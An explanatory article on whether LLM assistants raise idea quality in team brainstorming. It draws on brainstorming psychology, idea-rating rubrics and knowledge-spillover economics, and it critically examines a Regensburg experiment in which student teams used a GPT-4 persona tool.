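# Large language models, knowledge spillovers and idea quality in team innovation sessions

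## Team brainstorming and how experts rate ideas

Brainstorming is a way of solving problems in which group members suggest as many ideas as they can, build on one another's suggestions and hold back criticism. The American advertising executive Alex Osborn popularized it in the 1950s, and companies still use it to look for new products and services. Many teams now use a large language model (LLM) in these sessions, a program that is trained on very large amounts of text and answers in ordinary language. Researchers want to know whether these teams come up with better ideas than teams without an LLM and, if so, why.

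A typical test gives two teams of three the same task, such as designing a health service for older people. One team can ask an AI assistant questions, and the other works unaided. Each team submits a proposal, and a panel of experts scores both without knowing which team had help. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Ideation* (Gindert and Müller, 2024) reports an experiment of this kind with students in Regensburg, Germany. The judges were an industry innovator, an entrepreneur and an innovation researcher.

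If the team with the assistant scored higher, the cause would still be unclear. The assistant may have supplied knowledge the members lacked, which economists would call a knowledge spillover. It may instead have helped them share ideas they already had, or it may only have written the proposal better. Distinguishing these explanations requires some knowledge of how ordinary teams lose ideas and what exactly the judges are scoring.

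### How a session runs and where ideas go missing

A session has three stages, though real teams often mix them. The members first generate ideas, and all the distinct ideas they hold by the end make up the idea pool. They then screen the pool by comparing the ideas and keeping a few. Finally, they develop those few into something concrete. *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea* (Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich, 2010) gives the example of a film studio, which typically considers several hundred plot summaries for a new film and develops only a few.

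In 1958, psychologists first tested Osborn's claim that the average person can think up twice as many ideas in a group as alone. They had people brainstorm for 12 minutes, either alone or in groups of four. To compare the two fairly, they pooled the ideas of four people who had worked alone, counting any repeated idea once. These pooled teams, which psychologists call nominal groups, had nearly twice as many different ideas as the groups that had talked. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) listed 22 experiments that made this comparison. Nominal groups did better in 18, and the four ties all came from studies of pairs.

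Diehl and Stroebe ran four experiments to find out why groups produce fewer ideas than the same number of people working alone. One possible cause was free riding. If only the group's total counts, a member can leave the work to others. They asked 48 schoolboys for ideas on relations between Germans and foreign guest workers, and told some that the researchers would compare individual performances and others that only pooled totals mattered. Expecting an individual comparison raised output a little, but working apart raised it far more. Groups of four that worked together produced 32 ideas on average when they expected an individual comparison and 24 when they expected a collective one. Nominal groups, whose four members worked apart and had their ideas pooled, produced 84 and 65.

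Fear of judgement, or evaluation apprehension, was another possible explanation for why groups do worse. Students who brainstormed alone about life in the suburbs had about 63 ideas each in normal conditions and 31 when they believed that judges were listening behind a one-way mirror. If this fear explained the weakness of groups, though, adding judges should hurt people working alone more than people in a group, who already have an audience. Diehl and Stroebe found no significant difference between the two, but they had only two groups in each of eight conditions, so they could easily have missed one.

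The clearest result concerned production blocking, the loss in output because only one person can speak at a time. Diehl and Stroebe put students in separate rooms, each with a panel of lights that showed when one of the other three was talking. Some students had to wait until no other light was on before speaking, while others saw the same lights but could ignore them.

| Condition | Ideas per four people |
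|---|---|
| Real group around a table | 56 |
| Separate rooms, wait your turn, hear the others | 38 |
| Separate rooms, wait your turn, hear nothing | 46 |
| Separate rooms, talk at any time | 103 |
| Ordinary individual sessions | 106 |

Having to wait to speak was enough on its own to halve output, whether or not people could hear what the others said. The real groups talked for only 73 percent of their sessions, so they were not short of time. Diehl and Stroebe suggested that people can hold only a few ideas in mind at once, so someone waiting to speak cannot develop new ones. Each condition had only three groups, but the gap is very large, and a later review by Stroebe and Diehl also named blocking as the main cause.

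Mullen, Johnson and Salas (1991), in *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups*, statistically combined earlier studies and found larger productivity losses in bigger groups, and when people spoke their ideas into a tape recorder rather than writing them down. This matters for any experiment with an assistant, because the assistant changes how people work as well as what they know. A team that types to an assistant is writing, and some of its advantage could come from that.

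### Knowledge that stays with one member

Teams also lose knowledge that members never mention. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) had groups of four students choose among three invented candidates for student president. Candidate A was the strongest, with eight good points against four each for B and C. When every member had read all the information about the candidates, 83 percent of the groups chose A.

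In the other groups, each member's sheet had only two of A's eight good points, a different two for each person. Together the four members still had all the information, and the researchers had warned them that their sheets might differ. Only 18 percent of these groups chose A. Stasser and Titus explain this partly by odds, since a fact that four people know has four chances of coming up and a fact that one person knows has only one. People also tend to bring up whatever supports the choice they already favour. After the discussion, members remembered more points in favour of the winner than before, although most of them had read those points at the start.

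Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, found that groups of three also favoured information all members already had when working out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. Decision quality depended only on how much unshared information the groups discussed. Both experiments involved choosing between options, whereas a brainstorming team has to invent them and has no fixed set of facts to piece together. Still, a company brings an engineer, a marketer and a nurse together because each knows something the others don't, and these results give little reason to expect that they will share it in the meeting.

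### The nominal group as a hard baseline

A nominal group is difficult to beat because nobody waits or performs for colleagues, and the group gets credit for every distinct idea. According to Stroebe and Diehl, even the best remedies for blocking had only brought group members up to what they would have managed alone. If a team with an assistant outperforms an unaided team, the assistant may therefore only have offset the losses caused by working in a meeting. To show a larger benefit, a researcher would also need a nominal group in the experiment.

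The nominal group also has a weakness, because nobody in it has to choose among the ideas. Girotra and colleagues therefore tested a hybrid, in which people work alone first and then meet. Hybrid groups produced about three times as many ideas per unit of time as teams that met throughout. Their ideas were better on average, and they were also better at recognising their best ones. Ideas that built on an earlier one were no better than the rest, and if anything slightly worse, although Osborn had recommended building on other people's ideas.

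For a company deciding whether to buy an assistant, the most important comparison is usually still with the unaided team, since that is what the company has now.

### What the judges score

Judging whether some ideas are better than others requires a definition of "better". Dean, Hender and colleagues (2006), in *Identifying Quality, Novel, and Creative Ideas*, reviewed 90 studies and found that researchers used words such as "creative" in incompatible ways. Some required a creative idea only to be novel, while others also required it to work. They proposed four dimensions for rating ideas: novelty, workability, relevance and specificity. Each dimension has sub-dimensions with a described scale. Their abstract lists two sub-dimensions per dimension, but Gindert and Müller score three under specificity, for a total of nine.

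An invented example may help. A health insurer asks how people over 75 who live alone could miss fewer doses of their medicine. A team proposes that the pharmacy pack each day's pills in a dated pouch. The patient leaves the empty pouch in the letterbox, the letter carrier collects it on the next round, and the pharmacy phones whenever a pouch is missing. One judge might mark the idea like this, from 1 to 7:

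| Dimension | Sub-dimension | What it measures | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Originality | How rare, ingenious or surprising the idea is | 6 | Few people would think of the post |
| Novelty | Paradigm relatedness | How far the idea departs from the usual approach | 5 | It replaces devices and nurses with an existing daily visit |
| Workability | Acceptability | Whether it fits law, custom and people's sense of what is proper | 3 | Letter carriers learn who takes medicine |
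| Workability | Implementability | How easily someone could put it into practice | 4 | The postal service would have to agree |
| Relevance | Applicability | Whether it addresses the stated problem | 7 | It is about missed doses and nothing else |
| Relevance | Effectiveness | How well it would solve the problem | 3 | An empty pouch does not prove that anyone swallowed the pills, and the call comes a day late |
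| Specificity | Implicational explicitness | Whether it links actions to their results | 5 | Missing pouch, then phone call; what follows is vague |
| Specificity | Completeness | Whether it covers who, what, where, when, why and how | 4 | Nobody knows who pays |
| Specificity | Clarity | How clearly the text expresses it | 6 | Plain wording |

The average is 4.8. If someone writes up the same scheme with a budget, a timetable and a paragraph on what the pharmacist does after the call, the three specificity marks might rise to 7. With the other six marks unchanged, the average would rise to 5.4, even though the idea is still to have the letter carrier collect pouches. An LLM can easily produce fluent, complete text, so a gain mostly in specificity is weak evidence that a team had a better idea, and even weaker evidence that new knowledge reached the team.

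How researchers combine the marks can add to this problem. Gindert and Müller's overall score is the plain average of all nine marks, which gives specificity a third of the weight instead of a quarter. Kuzmickaja, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *In Need of Creative Mobile Service Ideas?*, left specificity out when they compared children's and adults' ideas for mobile phones, citing advice from Dean and colleagues to measure it only when it is a main focus of the study.

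*FlexMind* (2025), a study of an LLM tool for developing ideas, scored novelty, feasibility and value and combined them with a geometric mean, which lowers the score of ideas with uneven marks. For two marks, the geometric mean is the square root of their product, so an idea with a 7 and a 1 gets 2.6, while an idea with two 4s gets 4, although both average 4. *A Review of LLM-Assisted Ideation* (2025) lists many more criteria, including uniqueness, functionality and inspiration, and several appear in only one study. Two experiments that both report "higher quality" may therefore have measured rather different things.

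### Blind ratings and agreement between judges

In a blind rating, the judges do not know which condition produced an idea. Gindert and Müller removed the teams' names and mixed all the proposals in one database before the panel saw them. In principle, this keeps a judge's hopes or doubts about AI from affecting the scores. But it cannot hide writing style, so a judge who has read a lot of LLM text may well guess where a smooth, evenly structured proposal came from.

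Researchers also check whether the judges agree, often using the intraclass correlation (ICC). It normally lies between 0 and 1 and gives the share of the variation in scores that comes from the ideas rather than the judges. For example, if one judge gives four ideas 3, 4, 5 and 6 and a stricter judge gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the two rank the ideas identically. But ICC(2,k), which describes the reliability of the judges' average score, is 0.87 rather than 1 because it treats the difference in strictness as error. In *FlexMind*, two experts rated each task, and their ICC(2,k) for novelty was 0.77 on both tasks, which the researchers called good.

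Looser measures of agreement can make raters look more consistent than they are. Diehl and Stroebe reported agreement of about 94 percent, but they counted two ratings on a five-point scale as agreeing if they differed by at most one point. Two people choosing ratings at random would agree 52 percent of the time under that rule.

Judges can also agree on a rating that is wrong. Licuanan, Dailey and Mumford (2007), in *Idea evaluation*, describe a common tendency to underestimate the originality of truly novel ideas. If expert panels share this tendency, they will score the most unusual proposals too low, whichever team wrote them. How novel an idea seems also depends on what the judge has already seen. Someone who works in home care may have heard of the pouch scheme, or something like it, years ago.

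### Effects in standard deviations

One study uses a seven-point scale and another a ten-point scale, so a gain of 0.8 points means little by itself. Researchers therefore use Cohen's d, which is the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. If teams with an assistant average 5.0, unaided teams average 4.2 and the SD is 1.0, the effect is 0.8 SD. If the scores also follow a bell curve, about 79 percent of the ideas from assisted teams would score above the unaided average. With an SD of 2.0, the same 0.8-point gain would be an effect of only 0.4 SD. Gindert and Müller follow the usual convention and call anything above 0.8 large.

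The number of judges also affects this figure. If the real quality of ideas varies with an SD of 0.8 points, each judge adds random error with an SD of 1.0, and the assistant raises quality by half a point, the effect is 0.39 SD with one judge per idea. For the same ideas, it is 0.53 SD with the average of four judges, because their errors partly cancel and the scores vary less. SD effects make different studies roughly comparable, but a small gap between two of them doesn't mean much.

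### Why the best idea matters more than the average

Most experiments report average quality, but a company that brainstorms wants one or two ideas worth building. Girotra and colleagues write that most organisations would prefer 99 bad ideas and one outstanding idea to 100 merely good ones. A manufacturer would prefer 100 good units, because it would have to scrap the 99 bad ones, whereas bad ideas are easy to discard.

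If each idea is a random draw from a distribution of quality, the expected quality of a group's best idea rises with the number of ideas, their average quality and the spread of their quality. The effect of spread is the least obvious. A 2009 manuscript by Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich compares a pool in which every idea rates 5 out of 10 with one in which half rate 9 and half rate 1. The averages are the same, but anyone who can pick the best idea should want the second pool. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) repeat the argument for LLMs in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, where they liken ideas to financial options because their owner can drop the poor ones.

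Suppose a team has ten ideas whose quality follows a bell curve with an average of 4 and an SD of 1. Its best idea will score about 5.5 on average. Tripling the number of ideas to 30, raising the average by half a point, or widening the spread by a third would each increase that score to about 6.0. An assistant could affect the number of ideas, their average quality or their spread, and it could raise one while lowering another. If it made every idea decent and none extraordinary, average quality would rise while the best idea stayed the same or got worse.

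The model assumes independent draws, so the count should include only distinct ideas. Ten versions of the pouch scheme do not count as ten draws. Spread in quality is also different from idea diversity, which is how much the ideas differ in content. Twenty very different ideas can all be mediocre. For human brainstormers, at least, having more ideas does seem to mean having more good ones. In Diehl and Stroebe's experiment with the schoolboys, the average ratings for originality and feasibility hardly differed between real and nominal groups, but the nominal groups had 13 and 6 good ideas under the two sets of instructions, while the real groups had 3 and 2.

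Girotra and colleagues count a team's ability to recognise its best idea as a fourth factor, without which the other three are useless. Their hybrid groups were better at this than their teams, but both were poor at it in absolute terms. Stroebe, Nijstad and Rietzschel (2014), in *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups*, report that people choosing among ideas prefer feasible ones to original ones. A team may therefore reject an excellent idea for a safer one. When each team submits a single proposal, as in Regensburg, the expert's rating combines how well the team generated, selected and wrote up its idea, and an AI assistant could have helped with any of these steps.

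## What knowledge-spillover theory predicts

A knowledge spillover happens when one party produces knowledge and another uses it without paying its full cost. A chemist receives one by reading a rival's patent and learning which compounds to avoid. A team receives one when its LLM assistant supplies a fact that a stranger worked out and wrote down. Economists developed the idea to explain why economies grow, and later used it to explain why people start companies. Applying it to three people brainstorming with an LLM takes several inferences, some of them weak.

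### Why knowledge is hard to keep

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, concluded that a competitive market would very likely pay for too little invention. Passing information on often costs very little, so a single buyer can copy it and spoil the seller's market. Patents give only partial protection, because anyone who puts information to productive use reveals some of it, and employees take what they know to their next job. For example, an inventor who discovers that a certain metal resists high heat might collect fees from firms that use the metal for this reason. But a second inventor who hears of the result and tests related metals has also used the information, and patent law would have to be impossibly subtle to make that inventor pay.

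Buyers also face a problem, because they cannot tell what information is worth until they have it, and by then they have no reason to pay for it. A team with an assistant faces a milder version of this problem. The answers cost almost nothing, but members who know little about the subject cannot easily tell a valuable answer from one that is plausible but useless.

Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, explained spillovers with two properties of goods. A good is rival if one person's use of it prevents another's, and excludable if its owner can stop others from using it. The design of a disk drive is nonrival because a firm that has paid engineers for it can open a second factory and double its output without designing the drive again. The design is also only partly excludable, and the uses its owner cannot prevent are spillovers. A skill such as addition is rival because it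 belongs to one person, who cannot be in two places at once, and teaching a second person takes as much work as teaching the first. An LLM learns from text, so it should be much better at spreading written facts, which resemble the design, than a nurse's experience, which resembles the ability to add.

### The spillover pool

To measure spillovers, economists need a figure for how much outside knowledge each firm or industry can use. Griliches (1998), in *The Search for R&D Spillovers*, which first appeared in 1992, gives the usual formula:

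Sᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ Kⱼ

Here Sᵢ is the pool of outside knowledge that industry i borrows, Kⱼ is the knowledge available in another industry j, and the weight wᵢⱼ is the fraction of Kⱼ that industry i effectively uses. The weight should fall as the distance between the two industries grows. Suppose a maker of pill dispensers can draw on 100 units of knowledge from medical-device firms with a weight of 0.3, and on 400 units from carmakers with a weight of 0.02. Its pool is (0.3 × 100) + (0.02 × 400) = 30 + 8 = 38 units. The carmakers contribute only 8 of these units, although they have four times as much knowledge as the medical-device firms.

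Distance is hard to define. Griliches asks whether the leather industry is closer to food or to textiles. Some researchers have measured it by trade between industries, others by patents. Adam Jaffe counted two firms as close if they took out patents in the same technical classes. In his estimates, firms had higher output and more patents when the firms close to them did more research, but also lower profits, presumably because those firms were often competitors.

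Griliches also warns against confusing spillovers with cheap purchases. Many industries became more productive by buying computers whose prices did not reflect how much the machines had improved, which he treats as a problem of measuring prices. In a true spillover, researchers in one industry borrow ideas from the results of another, even if the two don't trade. Makers of cameras and of scientific instruments, for example, may buy little from each other and still learn a lot. By the same distinction, a team receives a spillover when it uses an assistant to pick up an idea from somebody else's work, but not when it uses the assistant as a cheap, good tool for typing up a proposal.

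Spillovers between firms seem to be large. In one set of 17 industrial innovations that Griliches cites, the median return to society was 56 percent, compared with 25 percent for the innovating firm. He accepted the general finding, but noted that case studies favour successful inventions and that researchers may not publish weak results. He also distrusted studies in which industries improved at the same time, since a business cycle can lift them all. Randomly giving some teams an assistant solves that problem and shows whether the assistant raised the ratings, but not whether it did so by supplying knowledge.

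### Unused knowledge and new firms

In models like Romer's, knowledge spills over automatically. Zoltan Acs, David Audretsch and their co-authors thought this left out a stage, because firms and universities produce a great deal of knowledge that nobody turns into a product. *The Missing Link*, a joint paper by Audretsch, Braunerhjelm and colleagues, therefore places a "knowledge filter" between knowledge in general and knowledge of economic use. In symbols, E = θK, where K is all knowledge, E is the part that people commercialise and θ is the share that gets through, which is lower when the filter is thicker. Gindert and Müller cite an estimate that only 1 to 2 percent of knowledge reaches the market, but that figure comes from inventions at American universities, which are a small part of all knowledge.

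The knowledge spillover theory of entrepreneurship (KSTE) explains who uses the rest. Audretsch and Keilbach argue in *The Theory of Knowledge Spillover Entrepreneurship* that managers cannot calculate the odds that a truly new idea will succeed, and that large organisations facing this kind of uncertainty tend to leave things as they are. An employee who values the idea more than the managers do may leave and start a company. If the new company does not fully pay the old one for the knowledge, for instance through a licence, the knowledge has spilled over. The theory predicts more start-ups where others invest more in research, and Audretsch (1995) found this pattern across industries. Carlsson, Acs and colleagues (2007) report that existing firms in the United States commercialised most of the research from the early post-war surge, and that new ventures have done more of this in recent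 decades.

Founders use ideas that established firms leave undeveloped, so Audretsch and Keilbach expect a thicker filter to create more openings for them. The theory therefore implies that AI would reduce those openings if it weakened the filter. If established firms produce 100 usable ideas and develop 10, they leave 90 for others. If better tools let them develop 40, they leave 60.

### Absorptive capacity and tacit knowledge

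People also have to understand knowledge before they can use it. Absorptive capacity, a term from Cohen and Levinthal (1990), is the ability to recognise, understand and apply knowledge from outside, and it depends on what one already knows. For example, a pharmacist who reads that moisture spoils a certain drug once it leaves its original packaging will see at once that the scheme for packing an older patient's pills in dated pouches won't work for that drug, but a marketing student who reads the same sentence may not. Firms differ in the same way, and some of the models Griliches reviews assume that a firm borrows more from others when it does more research of its own.

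Tacit knowledge is what people can do or judge but cannot fully put into words. A home-care nurse may sense from the state of a kitchen that a patient has stopped taking medicine, but be unable to list the signs. Such knowledge spreads mainly through contact between people, which is one reason KSTE researchers expect spillovers to be strongest near their source. Audretsch, Belitski and Fiedler (2025), in *The knowledge spillover theory of entrepreneurship and innovation*, write that physical closeness matters especially for tacit knowledge, although social and organisational ties can partly replace that closeness.

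Gindert and Müller use the well-known SECI scheme (socialisation, externalisation, combination and internalisation) to describe how tacit knowledge moves. People learn tacit skills by working together, put some of them into words, combine those words with other written knowledge, and practise the result until it becomes second nature. An LLM is obviously useful for combining written knowledge, but its role in the other three processes is less clear.

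### Three claims about LLMs

Gindert and Müller argue that LLMs weaken the knowledge filter, raise absorptive capacity and turn tacit knowledge into explicit knowledge. An LLM contains much of what people have written and, when asked an ordinary question, returns it in a form that fits the problem. Gindert and Müller therefore expected teams with an LLM to receive more spillover and so have better ideas.

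In KSTE, ideas mostly go unused because nobody knows whether they will sell and the people in charge are cautious. The claim about the filter confuses this problem with a lack of access to knowledge. Easier access to written knowledge does little to reduce the uncertainty or the caution. An assistant's sales forecast for a product nobody has tried is still a guess. Much of the unused knowledge is also in unpublished company files, which are not part of the public text a model is trained on.

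The claim about absorptive capacity is more convincing. An assistant can explain the moisture warning to the marketing student in plain words and point out what it means for the pouches, so the student needs less background. But the student must still think to ask, and must notice when the answer is wrong. It is also unclear whether the student's ability has grown or the assistant has only substituted for it. Researchers could test this by giving the same people a related task later, without the assistant. If these participants did no better than people who had never had an assistant, their own absorptive capacity had not risen.

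An LLM cannot have learned the nurse's feel for a kitchen from texts if nobody wrote it down. It may bring out patterns across thousands of texts that no single author stated, which is part of what Gindert and Müller have in mind. Its questions, such as what made the last three visits worrying, could also help the nurse put some of this knowledge into words. But that knowledge comes from the nurse, so if it reaches the rest of the team, it has passed from one member to another.

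Gindert and Müller did not measure any of these steps. They hypothesized that an LLM increases spillover and thereby raises idea quality, but they tested this only with the experts' quality ratings. They conclude that AI improved knowledge sharing, but they acknowledge as a limitation that the study does not fully explain what part spillover played.

### From regional growth to a 45-minute session

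The knowledge spillover theory of entrepreneurship (KSTE) is about new firms and regional growth, and usually focuses on individual entrepreneurs. A later version covers innovation more broadly and includes teams. Audretsch and colleagues report criticism that neither version is precisely formulated, and say that the contribution of AI spillovers to economic growth is "not well understood".

Two studies of AI are only loosely relevant to brainstorming. In one, European regions with more knowledge about AI had more innovative start-ups in AI industries, but not in other industries. In the other, which covered 14,143 British firms from 2004 to 2020, adopting AI improved innovation when it complemented a firm's own research. That result is consistent with absorptive capacity, but the data end before most firms had used an LLM.

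The time scale also differs. Griliches expected spillovers between industries to take a long time, because firms keep secrets and new products take years to develop. A student team submits its proposal after 45 minutes. It also starts no company that could carry knowledge through the knowledge filter, so KSTE applies to the session only by analogy. The older ideas transfer better, because knowledge can be easy to copy, spillovers can weaken with distance and absorptive capacity can matter without anyone starting a firm.

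In a session with an assistant, knowledge can reach a member from two directions. For a member i, the formula becomes

Sᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ Kⱼ + wᵢₐ Kₐ

where j now stands for each teammate and a for the assistant. The sum over teammates is member-to-member spillover. The last term is model-to-team spillover, knowledge from the assistant that other people originally wrote down. Calling an exchange between colleagues a spillover stretches the word a little, since one employer pays them both, but the engineer does use what the nurse spent years learning.

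Session time is limited, so reading the assistant's answers leaves less time to hear from teammates such as the nurse. Spillovers from the assistant can therefore grow while spillovers between teammates shrink, and a single rating of the final proposal will not reveal this shift.

### Five predictions

The economic literature provides the building blocks for the predictions below, but its authors were not writing about teams with an LLM.

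| | Prediction | Where it comes from | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People far from the needed knowledge gain more, if they can absorb it | Distance and absorptive capacity are in the literature; the application to LLMs is an inference | Specialists gain as much as capable outsiders |
| 2 | Gaps between specialists shrink | Inference from the formula | Engineers' and marketers' ideas differ as much as before |
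| 3 | Teammates may exchange less | Inference from limited time | Members mention as many of their own facts as before |
| 4 | Teams that draw on one source have more similar ideas | Inference, with some support from work on cities | Ideas from different teams vary as much as before |
| 5 | The assistant helps little where knowledge is private or tacit | The limits on tacit knowledge are in the literature; the application to LLMs is an inference | Gains are just as large on tasks that depend on such knowledge |

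Outsiders should gain most from an LLM assistant because they start with the least access to a field's knowledge, provided they can use enough of what they find. Suppose 100 published facts bear on a task. A specialist can find 70 of them unaided and 90 with the assistant, while an outsider can find 10 unaided and 80 with it. If the specialist can use nine-tenths of the facts they find and the outsider half, the specialist gains 18 usable facts and the outsider 35. If the outsider can use only a fifth, they gain 14, fewer than the specialist. The people who benefit most may therefore be those with a good general education and little knowledge of the field. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, cite a field study of customer-support staff in which an LLM mainly helped the less experienced. That result fits the prediction, although customer support is a different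 task from product innovation.

An engineer with an AI assistant can ask it what a marketer would have said, and a marketer can ask it about the engineering, so their proposals should become more alike. This depends on what they ask. If the engineer asks only engineering questions, the engineer's proposals could become more technical and differ even more from the marketer's.

An assistant might reduce exchange between teammates, because asking a colleague takes time and can be embarrassing, while asking the assistant is quick and private. Stasser and Titus found that groups already tend to leave out facts that only one member knows. But exchange could also rise. Gindert and Müller believe that an assistant makes people less reluctant to share ideas and reduces the blocking that comes from taking turns. An assistant designed to ask each member what the others might not know could well increase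 exchange.

An assistant could make teams' ideas more alike if it gives them the same facts. Suppose two unaided teams each use ten facts, two of which are the same. If an assistant then gives both teams the same five facts, they share seven out of fifteen, and the overlap rises from 20 to 47 percent. If it instead gives each team five facts the other lacks, the overlap falls to 13 percent. The result depends on how much the assistant's answers vary from team to team, though two teams can also do different things with the same facts. Jane Jacobs, who wrote about cities, argued that new ideas come from contact between unlike industries, as when a software developer borrows from health care. An assistant can give each team more such contacts, but if all the teams make the same ones, a company that runs twenty sessions may end up with fewer distinct ideas than it hoped for.

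Private and tacit knowledge limit an assistant in different ways. An insurer may know from its own records that an earlier reminder service failed because patients thought the calls were fraudulent. A public model has no access to those records, but if the insurer connected them to the assistant, this fact would be as easy to find as any other. Connecting more files would not give the assistant the nurse's judgement, because it is not written down in any of them.

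All five predictions take the stock of public knowledge as given, though heavy use of AI might shrink it. Kallel and El Louadi discuss a 2026 model by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar in which a person who works through a hard problem also adds a little to what everybody knows, as a programmer does by asking a question on a public forum. If an AI system answers privately, the programmer has less reason to make the effort, and the public loses that contribution. In Kallel and El Louadi's simplified version, public knowledge decays at a steady rate and human effort replaces it, so a permanent drop of a quarter in effort eventually reduces the stock by a quarter. The AI's answers also get worse because they depend on that stock. There is some evidence of such a drop in effort. In the six months after ChatGPT came out, questions on the programming site Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter relative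 to comparable platforms. But Kallel and El Louadi argue that public knowledge collapses only if people cut their effort sharply as AI improves, and Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar did not estimate how sharply they do. People may also spend the time they save on harder problems and publish what they learn. Some of the missing questions may have moved to private chats and company wikis, where the knowledge still exists but outsiders cannot use it.

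### A worked example

Suppose a nurse and a pharmacist are looking for ways to help patients miss fewer doses. Each knows ten relevant facts, four of which they have in common. Without an assistant, each mentions three of the six facts the other doesn't know. With one, they get five facts that are new to both, but they spend part of the session reading, so each mentions only two of the six.

| | Unaided | With assistant |
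|---|---|---|
| Facts both already know | 4 | 4 |
| Facts only the nurse knew, mentioned | 3 | 2 |
| Facts only the pharmacist knew, mentioned | 3 | 2 |
| New facts from the assistant | 0 | 5 |
| Total available to the team | 10 | 13 |
| Member-to-member spillover | 6 | 4 |

With the assistant, the team has three more facts to work with, but its members have learned less from each other. If a fact from a colleague's experience is worth v times as much as any other, the unaided team's facts are worth 4 + 6v in total and the assisted team's are worth 9 + 4v, which are equal when v is 2.5. If v is higher, perhaps because the nurse's and pharmacist's own facts concern the insurer's actual patients, the assistant has made the team worse off.

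The unaided team could also have done much better. If both members had written down everything they knew before talking, they would have had all 16 of their facts, three more than the team with the assistant. If they had then asked the assistant, they would have had 21 facts.

A transcript of the conversation can overstate how much new knowledge the assistant brought to the team. If the nurse already knew three of the assistant's five facts but had not yet mentioned them, all five would look new in the transcript, although only two were new to the team. To detect this, researchers would have to find out what each member knows before the session starts.

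### Other reasons for higher ratings

Ratings could also rise without any spillover. The team may have more ideas to choose from or a more fluent write-up. Members may try harder because the tool is new and fun. The software may lead them through a series of steps that would help just as much without a language model.

| Explanation | Data that would test it |
|---|---|
| More ideas to choose from | Blind ratings of every idea in the pool, with comparisons between equally large random samples |
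| Fuller text | Blind ratings after an editor has put all proposals into the same format and length without adding content |
| More motivation | Records of time and effort, and a group with an equally novel gadget that supplies no knowledge |
| A better-structured tool | A group with the same screens and steps but no language model |
| Model-to-team spillover | A test of members' knowledge before the session, and a record of which facts in the proposal came only from the assistant |
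| Member-to-member spillover | The same test, and a count of the facts that one member told another and the team then used |

These explanations can overlap. If one new fact about packaging prompted five new ideas, the spillover would have enlarged the pool of ideas. A researcher who treated pool size as a separate cause would then underestimate the fact's contribution. Economists who study industries sometimes trace knowledge through patent citations. A chat log is a far more detailed record, but it still doesn't show what the team would have come up with otherwise.

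A better experiment would vary the knowledge directly. Some teams could have an assistant that supplies facts, while others have one that only asks questions such as "What do you know about this that your colleagues may not?" If both assistants raised ratings equally, knowledge from the model could hardly be the main cause. A third group of teams could receive the assistant's facts on a printed sheet, without an assistant. If they did as well as the teams whose assistant supplied facts, the facts alone would be enough to explain the gain.

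## The Regensburg experiment: student teams with and without GPT-4

Gindert and Müller presented their experiment as a test of the knowledge spillover theory of entrepreneurship (KSTE). Student teams with an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4 worked on the same two tasks as unaided teams. Three experts scored the proposals on a seven-point scale, and the teams with the assistant scored about one point higher. That gain remains under a stricter analysis than the one Gindert and Müller published, but their experiment cannot show whether knowledge spillover caused it.

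### Participants and tasks

The 70 participants studied business, economics or information systems at the University of Regensburg and formed 24 teams of about three. According to *Impact of GenAI on ideation and innovation team performance* (Gindert, 2024), the page that accompanies the data, the researchers first assigned students at random to the two conditions and then formed random teams within each. The published averages are consistent with 12 teams per condition.

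Each team first designed a product or service for older people's health care, then a business model for the car industry in an age of self-driving cars. Teams had up to 45 minutes per task and submitted one proposal for each, for a total of 48. Students earned bonus points, and the prize for the best idea was a month of ChatGPT Plus.

Teams in the two conditions worked in separate rooms. To avoid the John Henry effect, in which people who know they are competing with a new method sometimes try harder than usual, nobody told the unaided teams that others had AI. The unaided teams entered their answers in Google Forms. The other teams heard an introduction to the AI tool, asked questions about it and then worked in it. The judges scored the anonymised proposals from 1 to 7 on the nine sub-dimensions of Dean and colleagues.

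Gindert and Müller call this a framed field experiment. However, *Types of experiments* describes a taxonomy in which laboratory experiments normally use students and field experiments recruit people from the market or setting under study. The Regensburg participants were students, so the study is closer to a laboratory experiment with realistic tasks.

Using students also affects what we can learn about spillovers from the results. The students had taken courses in strategy and international management but knew little about innovation in health care or cars. If outsiders gain most from an assistant, as spillover theory suggests, this group should have gained a lot. But no nurses or car engineers took part, so we can't tell whether the students gained more than specialists would have. Because the students had similar training, they probably had less to teach one another than members of a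 company team with mixed backgrounds would.

### The persona tool

Gindert and Müller built their own software and refined it in three usability studies with 15 people. It worked as follows:

1. A team member typed in a problem.
2. The software split the problem into parts and turned them into detailed queries for GPT-4.
3. The model created four personas, imaginary experts with specialities that suited the problem. For a task about older patients, they might include a geriatric nurse and an insurance manager.
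4. The personas joined the team's chat, where they suggested ideas and commented on those of the members.
5. The software kept feeding the transcript of the conversation back to the model, so that it would not repeat itself.
6. The team discussed its solution and entered it in the tool, which saved it only once the members agreed.

A team could also describe its problem more precisely and generate new personas. The software recorded every input, along with who made it and when.

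Gindert and Müller set the model's temperature to zero. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each word, and at zero it should always pick the most likely one. They write that this ensured deterministic outputs and made the teams' results easier to compare. In practice, models vary even at this setting. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) put the same questions to five models ten times at temperature zero in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*. One of the models was GPT-4o, a close relative of the model used in Regensburg, which answered 100 college mathematics questions. It did not produce identical text in all ten runs for any of them, and it chose the same answer every time for only half. Longer outputs varied more, which matters here because brainstorming produces long outputs.

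This probably did little harm to the experiment, because twelve teams that type different things will get different help at any temperature. The setting may matter more for idea diversity, since a model that always favours the most likely wording could give similar suggestions to teams that ask similar questions.

### Ratings, times and satisfaction

The table shows the average marks in each condition. The last column gives the t statistic, the difference between the two averages divided by its standard error. The standard error estimates how much that difference would vary by chance from one sample to the next. With 48 independent ideas, a t above about 2.01 is significant at the usual 5 percent level.

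| Criterion | With assistant | Unaided | Difference | Gain | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
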